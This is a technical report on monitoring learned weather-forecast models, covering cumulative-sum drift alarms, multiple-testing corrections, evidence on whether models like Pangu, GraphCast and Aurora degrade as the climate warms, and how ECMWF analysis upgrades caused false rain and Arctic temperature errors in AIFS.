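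Resampling short blocks from a single year can show how much that year's average might vary with a different mix of weather spells, but not the effect of weather missing from the record, such as a strong El Niño. Estimating that effect takes many years of forecasts from the same system.

### Cumulative-sum charts

A 5% chance of a false alarm applies to a single test, but people who monitor a model test it repeatedly. If nothing has changed, twelve independent monthly tests have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Cumulative-sum charts, which factories have used since the 1950s to detect small shifts in production, suit repeated testing.

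Let d_t be the difference between the model's error and the reference's on day t, after subtracting its usual average and dividing by its standard deviation. The chart keeps a running total,

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + d_t − k),

and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold h. The allowance k is usually half the shift that the user wants to detect. For a bias of 0.3 K and a standard deviation of 1 K, k is 0.15. If the first four differences are +0.9, −0.4, +0.6 and +0.3, the total goes to 0.75, 0.20, 0.65 and 0.80. While the model is stable, the allowance keeps pulling the total back towards zero. After a shift of 0.3, the total rises by an average of 0.15 a day. A second chart with the signs reversed looks for a shift in the other direction.

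A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. A standard approximation, for a single chart and independent, normally distributed differences, gives these averages:

| Threshold h | Time to a false alarm | Delay in detecting a 0.3 K shift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 years | 53 days |
| 15 | 7.4 years | 86 days |
| 20 | 34 years | 119 days |

Each step in the table adds about a month of delay and cuts false alarms to roughly a fifth. Where to stop depends on whether a wasted investigation is worse than another month of biased forecasts. Running a second chart for shifts in the other direction roughly doubles false alarms.

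Correlation between days also makes false alarms more common than the table suggests. To allow for this, the user can use a block bootstrap to build many artificial histories from a period when the model was performing well, run the chart on each, and choose a threshold that gives an acceptable number of alarms. The chart should use paired differences, because a chart of raw errors could raise an alarm in any winter that is hard to forecast.

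### Watching many variables and regions

Testing each additional variable, region or lead time adds another chance of a false alarm. With N independent tests at the 5% level and no real change, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^N, which is 19% for four tests and 81% for 32.

ECMWF's scorecard for version 2 of AIFS Single covers 11 regions and 10 lead times, which gives 110 comparisons for each variable and score. If the two versions were equally good, five or six comparisons would appear significant on average. Because the regions overlap and neighbouring lead times are correlated, false results tend to cluster and so look more convincing. In Geer's rounding experiment, the altered copy could seem better or worse for three or four forecast days in a row. Geer estimates that a full set of medium-range scores for the large-scale flow outside the tropics amounts to only about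 four independent tests, one for shorter and one for longer lead times in each hemisphere.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 110 tests, an average must then be about 3.5 standard errors from zero, and the paired example needs 210 days instead of 87. This is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap. Pohle and colleagues account for the overlap by using the bootstrap to estimate how large the biggest chance deviation among all the comparisons tends to be, then widening every confidence interval to match. But when dependence over time is strong, they prefer the Bonferroni version, because its extra width helps offset the bootstrap's tendency to understate uncertainty.

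Their weather example compares forecasts of European temperatures in 2022 at 35,200 grid points and 31 lead times. A separate 5% test for each combination would produce about 55,000 false positives on average if the models were equally good. With the wider intervals, a probabilistic version of the learned model Pangu-Weather was significantly better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble up to about 100 hours ahead, and the ensemble was more accurate beyond 150 hours.

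### A monitoring design that others could copy

Most of this applies beyond weather. Anyone who runs a predictive model can store the signed error of each prediction once the outcome is known, and track the average of those errors alongside the RMSE. The reference has to predict exactly the same cases. For example, *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (Chen, Uebbing and colleagues, 2026) used only the stations and times for which all three of its forecasts had a value.

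The averages also need to be split into subgroups. A model that is 0.3 K too warm over half the world and 0.3 K too cold over the other half has no overall bias. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on evaluating learned weather models, scores regions separately because a global average cannot show whether a model is reliable in a particular place. Smaller groups take longer to test because they contain less evidence, so it makes sense to raise alarms only for a few groups where errors would do the most harm and to use the rest for diagnosis.

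Choosing a frozen reference is harder outside meteorology because other fields usually have no physics-based model. An old copy of the same learned model is useful for judging upgrades, but it cannot reveal ageing, because both copies would age in the same way. A simple statistical rule or a system built on different principles is a better choice, even if it is less accurate, as long as the cases that are hard for the deployed model are also hard for the reference.

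The team should write down the alarm rule before monitoring begins, including the measure, the subgroups, the threshold and the person who must respond. Otherwise, they can easily search the results for a worrying or reassuring one. They can test the rule by adding an artificial bias of 0.3 K to old records and counting the days until the alarm. Where outcomes arrive late, as they often do in hospitals, the delay adds to the detection time. An alarm shows that the gap between the model and the reference has changed, but not why, so the team should first check whether the reference or the incoming data changed at about the same time.

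## Do learned models get worse as the climate warms?

A warming climate can make a learned model less accurate in two ways. The model may already be out of date when it enters service, because its training data describe, on average, the climate of decades ago. It may also lose accuracy during service, as the climate moves further from those data. Only the second effect means the model is getting worse over time, but much of the published evidence concerns the first or mixes the two.

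### Winter temperatures

The plainest sign of a lag comes from winter temperatures over land. Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, examined forecasts by Pangu and by a small version of FourCastNet, a learned model from Nvidia, for the five winters from December 2020 to February 2025. FourCastNet's training data end in 2015 and Pangu's in 2017, so the middle of both training periods falls in the late 1990s. The comparison covers all land except Antarctica and Greenland. These were the average errors against ERA5:

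| Model | Two days ahead | Nine days ahead | Hottest 10%, nine days ahead | Coldest 10%, nine days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | −0.35 K | −0.45 K | −0.91 K | close to zero |
| Pangu | −0.26 K | −0.07 K | −0.34 K | +0.12 K |

Landsberg and Barnes then looked for the five-year period in ERA5 that best matched the forecast temperatures. The best match was 15 to 20 years earlier than the forecast winters globally, and 20 to 25 years earlier in the eastern United States. The error was concentrated in the hottest forecasts, which is consistent with a shortage of hot examples in the training data. Those data contain two to three times as much weather at the cold extreme of present-day winters as at the hot extreme.

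They found a similar lag in ACE2, a learned climate model from the research institute Ai2 that simulates decades of weather rather than forecasting particular days. For 1996–2010, which its developers had left out of the training data, ACE2's winter land temperatures were 0.35 K too cold. They again resembled the climate of 15 to 20 years earlier, or about 30 years earlier in the eastern United States. The lag occurred even though ACE2 receives the carbon dioxide concentration as an input. A lack of warm examples can't fully explain it either, because the training data include most years from 2011 to 2022. However, the data go back to 1940, and the average training year was about 1975. Unlike the weather models, ACE2 had its largest errors in the coldest winter weather, which had warmed more than milder winter weather over much of the northern hemisphere.

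The evidence that warming caused the two weather models' errors is incomplete. The forecasts started from NOAA's analysis, but Landsberg and Barnes scored them against ERA5. If NOAA's analysis is colder than ERA5 over land in winter, part of the error was present before the forecasts began. As a check, they showed that a nine-day persistence forecast matches the present climate, but that forecast came from ERA5, so it could not reveal a difference between the two analyses. Pangu's average error also shrinks between day two and day nine, which is odd if the model is drifting towards an older climate. It would help to run a physics-based model from the same NOAA analyses, and to run the learned models for winters inside their training periods. If FourCastNet was also 0.4 K too cold in the winters around 2000, its error has little to do with warming.

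### Wind in northern Norway

Chen and colleagues compared forecasts for years inside and outside the training period. They used GraphCast and FourCastNet 3, a newer model trained on 1980–2016, to forecast wind speed at 12 stations in northern Norway 6 to 72 hours ahead. Both learned models started from ERA5 in every year, so upgrades to ECMWF's operational analysis could not affect their forecasts.

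Over 2016–2022, the RMSE was 2.94 metres per second for GraphCast, 2.96 for FourCastNet 3 and 2.89 for the IFS. Chen and colleagues extended the learned forecasts back to 2010 to include more years from the training period. FourCastNet 3's RMSE was 0.010 metres per second higher in the years after its training period than in the years within it, and GraphCast's was 0.049 lower. Neither change was statistically significant, as a block bootstrap with seven-day blocks gave 95% intervals of −0.077 to +0.096 for FourCastNet 3 and −0.144 to +0.047 for GraphCast.

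In the yearly comparison, FourCastNet 3 and GraphCast both fell further behind the IFS in 2018, but the gaps did not keep growing. FourCastNet 3 trailed the IFS by an average of 0.03 metres per second in 2016 and 2017 and by 0.09 from 2018 to 2022. GraphCast's average gap grew from 0.02 to 0.05. A change in the IFS is a more likely explanation than ageing of the models, because FourCastNet 3's training data ended a year before the jump and its gap was still small in 2017. *GraphCast* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, notes that ECMWF tends to upgrade the IFS once or twice a year.

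The test could also have missed a modest decline. ERA5's own winds, with no forecast involved, had an RMSE of 2.71 metres per second against the stations, because a grid cell cannot represent a narrow fjord. GraphCast's forecasts had an RMSE of 1.14 against ERA5. The squares add up almost exactly:

2.71² + 1.14² ≈ 2.94².

About 85% of GraphCast's squared error at the stations therefore comes from the mismatch between grid and station, which no forecast model on that grid could remove. A 10% rise in the remaining error, from 1.14 to 1.25, would have raised the RMSE at the stations by only about 0.05, roughly the upper end of GraphCast's interval. The result makes a large decline in wind forecasts there unlikely, but it provides little evidence about a small decline and none about temperature forecasts.

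### A model trained on the 1960s

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much longer gap between training and use in *Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate*. They trained Aurora, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on ERA5 data for 1959–1968 only, then ran it unchanged over 1969–2022. The mean squared error of its six-hour temperature forecasts rose from about 0.30 to 0.37 K², which is an 11% increase in RMSE, from 0.55 to 0.61 K. The mean squared error of a second version, which kept adjusting itself to recent errors, stayed near 0.25 K².

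For each year, Xiong and colleagues also measured how far the temperature distribution had moved from that of 1959–1968. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, the distance is

JS = √[ ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M) ],

where the sums run over all temperature ranges. It is zero when the distributions are identical and largest when they do not overlap at all. In years with a larger distance, the frozen model tended to make larger errors, with a correlation of 0.84.

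The correlation was just as strong for two upper-air variables, at 0.89 for temperature about 1.5 km above the ground and 0.87 for the large-scale flow. It was much weaker for winds, between 0.40 and 0.58, and only 0.06 for sea-level pressure. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the yearly variation in error that a straight-line relationship with the shift accounts for. That share is 71% for temperature near the ground, 16 to 34% for winds, and less than 1% for pressure. Xiong and colleagues suggest that pressure errors depend on where highs and lows are, which a global distribution of pressure values does not record.

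### Does the correlation show a cause?

Two quantities that both rise over time will correlate even if neither affects the other. Let r_XT be the correlation of the climate shift with the calendar year, and r_YT the correlation of the forecast error with the calendar year. If the shift and the error have nothing in common beyond their trends, their correlation with each other is

r_XY = r_XT × r_YT.

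For example, if the shift and the error correlate with the year at 0.93 and 0.90, the shared trend alone would make them correlate with each other at 0.84. The number of computers in the world also rose throughout the period, so it would probably correlate with Aurora's errors too.

A better test is whether errors were unusually large in years that were unusually warm *for their time*. The partial correlation measures this by removing the trend from both series:

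r_XY·T = (r_XY − r_XT r_YT) / √[ (1 − r_XT²)(1 − r_YT²) ].

In the example above, the correlation after controlling for year is zero. If both series correlated with the year at only 0.70, it would be 0.69, and the case for a real link would be much stronger. The published 0.84 is the correlation between the annual values without that control, so it is compatible with either result.

Growth of the observing network, rather than warming, could explain the increase in errors. ERA5 relies more on the IFS, a physics-based model, where observations are sparse. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) warns that a model trained on early years therefore learns partly from the IFS rather than from the atmosphere. Aurora's training decade came before the modern satellite network, so its errors against ERA5 could have grown as ERA5 became more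 realistic, even in a constant climate. The differences between variables do not show which explanation is right, because warming directly changes temperature and the height of pressure surfaces, but satellites have also improved the record of both.

Simulated data avoid this problem because a simulation has no observing network. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) reports an experiment with 336 networks that emulate parts of a climate model. The researchers trained each network on one season and tested it on the other three in the same region, which gave 1,008 tests. Errors grew with the distance between the training and test distributions, across regions and network designs. This makes it more plausible that the changing climate caused some of Aurora's extra error. But the difference between winter and summer is far larger than a few years of warming, so the experiment cannot show how much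 of that error the warming caused.

### Forecasts from a colder or warmer climate

Another way to isolate the effect of climate is to start the same model from conditions in different climates. Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024) were the first to test leading learned models this way, in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*. They ran ten-day forecasts with Pangu, GraphCast and an early AIFS, starting from every day of 1955, 2023 and a simulated 2049. The year 1955 was about 1.4 K colder than 2023, and the simulated 2049 was about 1.5 K warmer.

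Temperature RMSE was about the same in 2049 as in 2023, but the average error changed. Forecasts for 2049 cooled by 0.04 K per forecast day in AIFS and 0.07 K in Pangu, towards the climate of their training data. GraphCast showed almost no global drift, but only because cooling over land offset warming over tropical oceans. For 1955, AIFS and GraphCast forecasts warmed by 0.3 K over ten days, again towards their training climate. Pangu forecasts cooled by 0.03 K a day in both 1955 and 2023, so some of the model's cooling is a constant fault rather than an effect of climate change. All three models had a higher RMSE in 1955 than in 2023, but ERA5 had far fewer observations in 1955, with about 5,000 a day over land compared with 10,000 to 20,000 from 1979 onward.

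The data for the three years came from ERA5, the operational analysis and a simulation, so Rackow and colleagues repeated the test using only the simulation, for years including 2020, 2025 and 2049. A strong cold bias appeared only in 2049. This is better evidence of causation than Aurora's correlation, because neither the observing network nor the source of the data changed. The result also suggests that the effect was small for a climate only a few years beyond the training data.

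In *Architectural Sensitivity of AI Weather Prediction Models*, Amiramjadi, Roth and Nowack (2026) ran four models from the same three years and found that the drift depends on the model. GraphCast's forecasts drifted cold in 2049, most strongly over northern land in summer. Forecasts from GenCast, a learned ensemble model, drifted warm over the southern oceans, which a simple pull towards a colder training climate cannot explain. NeuralGCM, which combines learned components with a solver for the equations of motion, drifted least. Amiramjadi and colleagues report in their poster that RMSE near the surface grew at a similar rate in all three climates, while the average errors diverged in 2049.

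### GraphCast, retrained and run backwards

GraphCast's developers ran the most direct test of whether a learned model gets worse over a few years. They trained four versions on data from 1979 through 2017, 2018, 2019 or 2020, and tested all of them on 2021. Versions trained on more recent data generally did better, although the one that stopped at 2017 was still competitive with the IFS. The developers speculate that the newer versions exploit recent statistical patterns in the weather, but they say the reason is not fully understood.

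This shows that retraining helped, but not that the oldest version had declined. That version might have been as accurate in 2021 as in 2018 and still have been less accurate than a newer one. The newest version was also trained on 42 years of data rather than 39. The added years were better observed than most of the earlier ones, and *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast* cites another group that gained accuracy by training on data from after 2000 and attributed the gain to better observations. A fairer test would train both versions on the same number of years, for example 1979–2017 and 1982–2020, and also test them on a year before 1979. If the version trained on later data were more accurate on that year too, its advantage would have to come from better data rather than from a closer match to the present climate.

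A large archive of GraphCast forecasts is weak evidence on whether the model gets worse as the climate warms, because the model was trained on most of the years tested. For *UT-GraphCast Hindcast Dataset (1979–2024)*, Sudharsan, Singh and colleagues (2025) ran GraphCast from ERA5 for every day of those years. Two-day errors in the large-scale flow showed no significant trend from 1980 to 2023, and forecasts beyond seven days improved slightly. The team gives the training period as 1979–2019, which covers 40 of the 44 years in the trend. The overlap is probably larger, because the team says it used GraphCast's operational version, which was also trained on ECMWF's operational analyses for 2016–2021, according to *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026). Only 2022 and 2023 would then be new to the model, and two years are too few to show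 a trend.

Overlap between training and test years is easy to miss. *Caravan MultiMet* (2024), which describes a river forecasting dataset, originally stated that each year's forecasts came from a GraphCast model trained only on earlier years. According to a November 2026 correction, the GraphCast models had been trained on every year up to 2021, so only 2022 and 2023 are valid for testing.

### Why the results differ

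Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of score. Landsberg and Barnes measured bias, the average signed error, while Chen et al. judged ageing by RMSE, which a small bias barely changes. Rackow et al. and Amiramjadi et al. measured both on the same forecasts, and both found that the bias changed with the climate while the RMSE stayed about the same in the warmer climate.

Lead time matters for the same reason. Aurora's squared error grew by 0.07 K², which is what a uniform bias of 0.26 K would add. In a six-hour forecast, where other errors are small, that is an increase of almost a quarter. The five-day forecasts that Haiden scored for the US Midwest had an RMSE of 2.74 K, so adding 0.07 K² would raise their squared error by less than 1%. A study that uses only RMSE is therefore more likely to detect ageing in the first day of a forecast than in the second week, even though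 a bias may still be growing at that range.

The studies also examine different variables. Warming raises temperatures almost everywhere but has no such uniform effect on wind. Xiong and colleagues found a weaker link for wind than for temperature within a single model, so the lack of a clear decline in Norway does not contradict the cold winters in Landsberg and Barnes.

The size of the shift also varies widely between studies. Aurora's last test year came 54 years after its training data ended, and the simulated 2049 was 1.5 K warmer than 2023. Chen and colleagues tested at most six years beyond training, during which the world warmed by less than 0.2 °C. The comparison model also matters, because ECMWF keeps improving the IFS.

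### What this means over a few years

Developers usually replace an operational model within a few years, so the long experiments matter mainly for what they imply about a period that short. The table scales three of them down to four years of warming, or about 0.11 °C at the current rate. This scaling assumes the effect grows in proportion to time or warming, which none of the studies tested.

| Study | Measured effect | Scaled to four years |
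|---|---|---|
| Landsberg and Barnes, FourCastNet, nine-day winter temperature over land | 0.45 K too cold, about 26 years after the middle of the training period | 0.07 K colder |
| Rackow and colleagues, AIFS, ten-day temperature | 0.4 K too cold in a climate 1.5 K warmer | 0.03 K colder |
| Xiong and colleagues, Aurora, six-hour temperature | RMSE up 11% over about 50 years | RMSE up by just under 1% |

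The last figure may be too low, because the world has warmed faster in recent decades than it did in the 1970s. Even so, all three effects are small and hard to detect. With a paired reference and the 1 K standard deviation used earlier, detecting a 0.07 K bias in one place would take more than four years, and detecting a 0.03 K bias would take about 24. Pooling ten independent regions would cut those times to about five months and two and a half years. Local errors can also be larger than the average. FourCastNet's bias, for example, was twice as large in the hottest forecasts as overall.

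There is little direct evidence on whether learned models get worse over a few years. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a standard set of tests for learned models, found only small relative differences between scores for 2018 and 2020, but two years is a short interval. AIFS and several other learned models lost a little skill in daily use before October 2025. However, *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) notes that a fixed model in long service is exposed to changes in both the climate and the analysis systems, and operational scores combine the two effects.

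Researchers have good evidence that a large change in climate biases learned temperature forecasts, and some evidence that certain models already forecast winter temperatures that are too low. They have not yet shown that a few years of warming make a deployed model measurably worse. The data for a better test already exist. Pangu's training data end in 2017, so a team could start forecasts from ERA5 for every day since then and compare the model's signed temperature error over time with that of ECMWF's frozen ERA5 forecasts. Including the last few training years would show whether the error was there from the start. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) sets up a similar test for learned climate models, which must train only on 1979–2014 and then simulate 2015–2024. This test can show whether the models' simulated climate lags behind the real one after ten years, but not whether daily forecasts have become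 less accurate.

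## What happens when the input data change?

A learned weather model can also lose accuracy because its input data change, even if the climate does not. AIFS starts its forecasts from IFS analyses, so any IFS upgrade can change its input. ECMWF calls each version of the IFS a cycle, and two recent cycles have caused problems for AIFS. ECMWF discovered the first problem after AIFS had entered daily use, and the second before the new cycle went live.

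### Rain under clear skies

In 2025, AIFS Single kept forecasting rain at certain grid points in settled weather, even where there was no cloud. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* mentions a point in the Fens, a flat farming area in eastern England, and another in southern Mongolia. The false rain was usually 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm. It appeared in only some runs and could affect any part of a forecast or all of it. Maps of accumulated rainfall looked spotty, and Pinnington calls the fault "rain pox".

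The false rain came from the way AIFS used soil moisture. AIFS Single 1.0 was the first version to include soil moisture, as both an input and an output, for the top 28 cm of soil. In nature, the main link between rain and soil moisture is that rain wets the soil. The network had also learned a false link in the other direction, so some soil-moisture inputs led it to forecast rain.

Soil moisture is an unusually risky input because few instruments report it in real time, so its values are largely estimates. ECMWF's *Other causes of errors in temperature and dew point at 2m* explains that data assimilation adjusts soil moisture to compensate for errors in the forecast temperature and humidity near the ground. In a dry season, this adjustment can make the estimate for the top layer too wet even though no rain has fallen. A network that uses wet soil as a predictor of rain could then forecast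 rain during a drought.

The size of these adjustments depends on settings in the analysis software. ECMWF says that Cycle 49r1 changed one of them, the assumed error of the short soil moisture forecast. This is σ_f² in the formula for K, the weight the analysis gives a new observation. If σ_f² is a third of σ_o², doubling it raises K from 0.25 to 0.4, so the same mismatch changes the soil moisture by 60% more. The new setting may have caused the false rain, but Pinnington says only that a new cycle changed the initial soil moisture.

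That cycle was almost certainly 49r1, the only one ECMWF introduced for its daily forecasts between June 2023 and May 2026. It went live in November 2024. AIFS Single became operational three months later, on 25 February 2025, so the inputs had already changed by then. Its training data ended in 2022 and contained nothing from the new cycle.

ECMWF made an emergency fix to the soil moisture in the IFS on 14 May 2025 and later apologised for not telling users sooner (ECMWF, 2025). It also retrained AIFS Single and released the new model as version 1.1 on 31 July, but withdrew it the next day because the forecast files contained faulty metadata. ECMWF scheduled the second release for 27 August, the date Moldovan and colleagues give for version 1.1. The list of known issues gives only the July date.

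The retraining changed one number in the training objective, which is a weighted sum of squared errors:

L = Σ w_j (ŝ_j − s_j)²,

where j runs over the variables and w_j is the weight of each. ECMWF had given soil moisture too much weight, and cut it by a factor of 100. Because the errors are squared, an error in soil moisture now has to be ten times as large to count as much as before. Pinnington explains that the lower weight encourages the network to learn the dominant link, from rain to soil.

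The May fix corrected the soil moisture input, and the retraining made the network less dependent on it. Both were worthwhile because that input was going to change again a year later, when Cycle 50r1 included a new combined analysis of soil moisture and temperature.

### Why average scores missed it

ECMWF says the repaired model has equivalent skill and bias to the faulty one, and Pinnington reports small improvements in the scores. Those averages alone would have given little reason to suspect a fault.

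A rough calculation shows how little false rain at a few grid points can change the average error. AIFS has more than 500,000 grid points. Suppose 100 of them falsely receive 2 mm of rain a day, and the usual RMSE for daily rainfall is 5 mm. The false rain raises the mean squared error by 4 × 100 / 500,000 = 0.0008 mm², compared with a usual value of 25 mm². Even 25 mm at every faulty point would raise the mean squared error by only 0.5%. The fault might not affect scores based on rain gauges at all if no gauge stood near the faulty points.

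The choice of test year could also hide the error. Moldovan and colleagues calculated their average scores for version 1.1 from forecasts for 2023, when the IFS was running two older cycles, so those scores cannot show how a model responds to the soil moisture of Cycle 49r1. A map of the average error at each point in early 2025 would have been more useful, because an error of 2 mm a day adds up to 60 mm in a month, which is easy to see in a dry place.

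People who run the model themselves can also change its inputs by accident. In *Soil temperature representation in AIFS v1 and precipitation results*, a post on ECMWF's user forum, Slava reported that rainfall forecasts depended heavily on how the input file represented soil temperature over the oceans, where there is no soil. Someone explained in reply that the training data contain the sea surface temperature at those points. A file that leaves them blank or fills them in another way gives the network an input it wasn't trained on.

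### An upgrade that helped the IFS and harmed AIFS

Cycle 50r1 went live on 12 May 2026. ECMWF's *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1* describes a new ocean and sea ice model, and a change that lets the atmospheric model take sea surface temperatures directly from the ocean model. The cycle also represents snow on sea ice. Snow insulates the air from the warmer water beneath the ice, so it affects the temperature just above the surface.

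Chevallier, Clare and Lang (2026), in *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2*, report that the upgrade made the IFS's forecasts of surface weather 1 to 4% more accurate against station readings, except for temperature in the tropics. The new analysis describes the atmosphere better, but the existing AIFS models had learned from the old one, so their forecasts got worse when they started from the new one. Clare, Hahner and colleagues, in *Implementation of AIFS v2*, found that the models' errors in temperature two metres above the ground rose by up to 20%.

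Other statistical systems that use IFS output had to adapt too. One of them, ecPoint, converts the average rain forecast for a grid square into probabilities for single points within it. An important input is the share of rain that is convective, meaning it comes from showers and thunderstorms. Cycle 50r1 usually transfers 40% of the rain and snow in the convection scheme to another part of the model. Suppose 9 of the 10 mm forecast for a square used to count as convective, a share of 0.9. A 40% transfer would reduce the 9 mm to 5.4 mm and the share to 0.54, even though the weather is the same. The old ecPoint had class boundaries at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so it would put this square in a different class and apply the wrong correction. ECMWF recalibrated ecPoint before the new cycle went live.

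### Two ways to retrain AIFS

To prepare AIFS for the new cycle, ECMWF had five months of analyses from early versions of 50r1, covering mid-May to September 2024 and December 2024. Chantry and colleagues tried adding a final stage of fine-tuning on the new data alone. As an alternative, they tried mixing the new data with the older operational analyses in the existing fine-tuning stage.

The mixture worked better than the new data alone. When fine-tuned on only the new data, the network either overfitted, learning details of those months that did not hold at other times, or failed to learn the new analysis properly. The outcome depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network.

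The small amount of data probably explains much of this. Five months contain fewer than 700 six-hour intervals, whereas seven years contain about 10,000. Let α be the share of new data in the fine-tuning. The training objective is then

L = (1 − α) L_old + α L_new.

When the network trains on the new data alone, α is 1, so nothing in the objective penalises it for forgetting how the atmosphere behaves in February. With the mixture, α is well below 0.1 if every interval counts equally. The older data keep the network accurate across all seasons while the new data move it towards the new analysis. However, the older data also limit that move where the two analyses disagree, as seems to happen with Arctic temperature.

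### What remained wrong in the Arctic

ECMWF compared version 2 of AIFS Single with version 1.1 from January to March 2026. It started each version from its own analysis, 50r1 for version 2 and 49r1 for version 1.1, and scored it against that analysis. Most scores improved over the first five days of the forecast, but errors in near-surface Arctic temperature rose by as much as 30%. Clare and colleagues had described the remaining Arctic effect as small. The 30% figure comes from the months when sea ice is most extensive, and the new training data contained only one winter month, December.

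This comparison combines the effects of the new analysis and the new model. Write E(m, a) for the error of model m when it starts from analysis a and is scored against it. Then

E(v2, new) − E(v1.1, old) = [E(v1.1, new) − E(v1.1, old)] + [E(v2, new) − E(v1.1, new)].

The first bracket is the effect of the upgrade on the old model, and the second is the effect of replacing that model. Suppose the error of version 1.1 rises from 2.0 K to 2.8 K when the analysis changes, and version 2 has an error of 2.6 K with the new analysis. Users see an error 30% larger than before, although version 2 is more accurate than version 1.1 would have been. Chantry and colleagues measured the second bracket by starting both versions from the 50r1 analysis, and version 2 did better overall.

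The losses were smaller when ECMWF scored the forecasts against observations. One reason may be that the upgrade changed both the input and the analysis used as the truth. A forecast close to the old analysis then scores worse against the new one even if it is no further from the real temperature. But station scores could understate the losses, because few stations are in the places where the model got worse. The Arctic region in ECMWF's scorecard includes all land north of 60°N, where most of the stations are, whereas the largest losses were over sea ice.

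ECMWF decided that version 2 was still the right choice, and expects version 3 to improve as more data from the new cycle become available. The old version performed poorly with 50r1 data, and ECMWF's *Implementation of AIFS ENS v2* (2026) gives this as the reason for upgrading both systems on the same day.

### Catching faults in the observations

Upgrades are planned, but an instrument's data can also change without warning when a sensor ages or fails, or when radio signals interfere with a satellite. Dahoui and colleagues say that something affects the quality of the observations every week, and sometimes every day.

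To find these faults before the observations enter the analysis, ECMWF uses its routine comparison with the latest short forecast. The difference between the observation o and the forecast f is called the background departure:

d = o − f = e_o − e_f,

where e_o is the error of the observation and e_f that of the forecast. If both errors have a standard deviation of 1 K and are independent, a single departure has one of 1.4 K, so a new instrument bias of 0.2 K is invisible in one reading. The average of 10,000 independent departures has a standard error of only 0.014 K, and the bias then stands out clearly. Real satellite readings are not fully independent, but they are so numerous that ECMWF can detect a small bias in an instrument far sooner than the same bias in a daily forecast.

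An average departure could come from an error in either the instrument or the forecast. If one satellite disagrees with the forecast and others nearby do not, that satellite is probably at fault. Weather centres also compare their results, since a fault in a shared instrument should appear at all of them, while a mistake in one centre's processing should appear only there. Software flags unusual departures because people cannot check millions of observations by hand. ECMWF can then correct the flagged observations or stop using them.

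This protects AIFS from a faulty thermometer, but less so from a change in the analysis software. The soil moisture that caused the false rain was mostly calculated, so there were few direct measurements to compare it with. A separate check could compare each input variable with its training values for the same place and season. That check might still miss cases where each value is normal but the combination is new, such as soil that becomes wetter on a dry day. The surest test is to run the model on the changed inputs and look at the forecasts.

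### From ERA5 to ERA6

Replacing ERA5 with ERA6 will change the main training data for learned weather models. According to Hersbach and colleagues, ERA6 uses a grid spacing of 14 km instead of 31 km, adds an ocean component, and runs on IFS Cycle 49r2 instead of 41r2. Cycle 50r1 includes all the scientific changes in 49r2, so ERA6 will be much closer than ERA5 to the analyses AIFS uses every day.

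This could help with the Arctic problem. ERA6 and Cycle 50r1 use the same new sea-ice model, so developers will have many winters of training data with a similar treatment of ice, whereas version 2 had a single December. It should also reduce the mismatch between the two phases of AIFS training, which Moldovan and colleagues cite as one reason for giving soil moisture a low weight.

The first ERA6 data, due in late 2027, will start in 2007. Developers could train on those years alone, which would bring the average training year closer to the present climate but give them less than half as many years as AIFS uses now. They could instead use ERA5 for the years before 2007, but the change of software would create a jump in the training data, which a network might treat as a real change in the weather. Waiting for the rest of ERA6, which will go back to at least 1950, would avoid both problems.

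The risk is different for models already trained on ERA5, because ERA6 would be a new input for them. A team testing an old model for ageing should therefore keep starting it from ERA5 for as long as ERA5 is available.

The new reanalysis will also affect the frozen reference. If ECMWF replaces the ERA5 forecasts with more accurate ones from ERA6, the measured advantage of AIFS will drop that day, even though AIFS is as good as before. The first release of ERA6 will overlap with ERA5 by about two decades, which is long enough to run both references and measure the difference.

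### Upgrades compared with climate change

A 20% rise in temperature error is large compared with the measured effects of climate change. For a forecast with a standard deviation of 2 K and no bias, it is equivalent to adding a uniform bias b, where

b = 2 × √(1.2² − 1) ≈ 1.3 K.

At the current rate, the world would take about 50 years to warm that much. The cold bias in FourCastNet's winter forecasts, scaled to four years of warming, was 0.07 K. The comparison is rough because 20% is the largest increase ECMWF reported when the old AIFS models started from the new analysis, while the FourCastNet figure is an average over land. Even so, a single untested upgrade could do far more harm than several years of warming.

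Upgrades are easier to handle than warming because developers can run the old and new inputs side by side. Warming continues between upgrades, so a team that tests only on upgrade days could overlook a small bias that grows every year.

Upgrades also make that bias harder to measure, because an error record that spans several cycles contains jumps much larger than the trend. On the day Cycle 50r1 went live, ECMWF also stopped running Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast and Pangu. Their daily forecasts could have helped to show how the errors of unchanged models change over time, though the new analysis would have caused a jump in that record too.

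Frequent retraining helps with both problems. Moldovan and colleagues trained the new AIFS Single design on the new, longer dataset and on a shorter one that stopped in 2020. With the shorter dataset, the new design scored about the same as the previous AIFS, so most of the improvement in the upper air came from the added data. They recommend regular fine-tuning on recent analyses so the model can adapt to new IFS cycles. However, the longer dataset also had seven years of operational analyses instead of two, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from having newer data.

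### Testing before the inputs change

These two cases show why any team whose model depends on someone else's data should keep a register of upstream changes. The register should give the date of each change, the inputs affected, and whether any variable has changed its meaning. It should also include emergency repairs, because someone studying AIFS errors without knowing about the fix of 14 May 2025 could easily mistake its effect for a change in the weather.

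The team then needs samples of the new data before the switch, so that it can run the current model on the old and new inputs for the same days. If the forecasts differ, it should map the differences, because a fault at a few points may barely change the average. AIFS takes about two and a half minutes to produce a ten-day forecast, so running one forecast a day from both the old and new inputs for 90 days would take about seven and a half hours on a single graphics processor.

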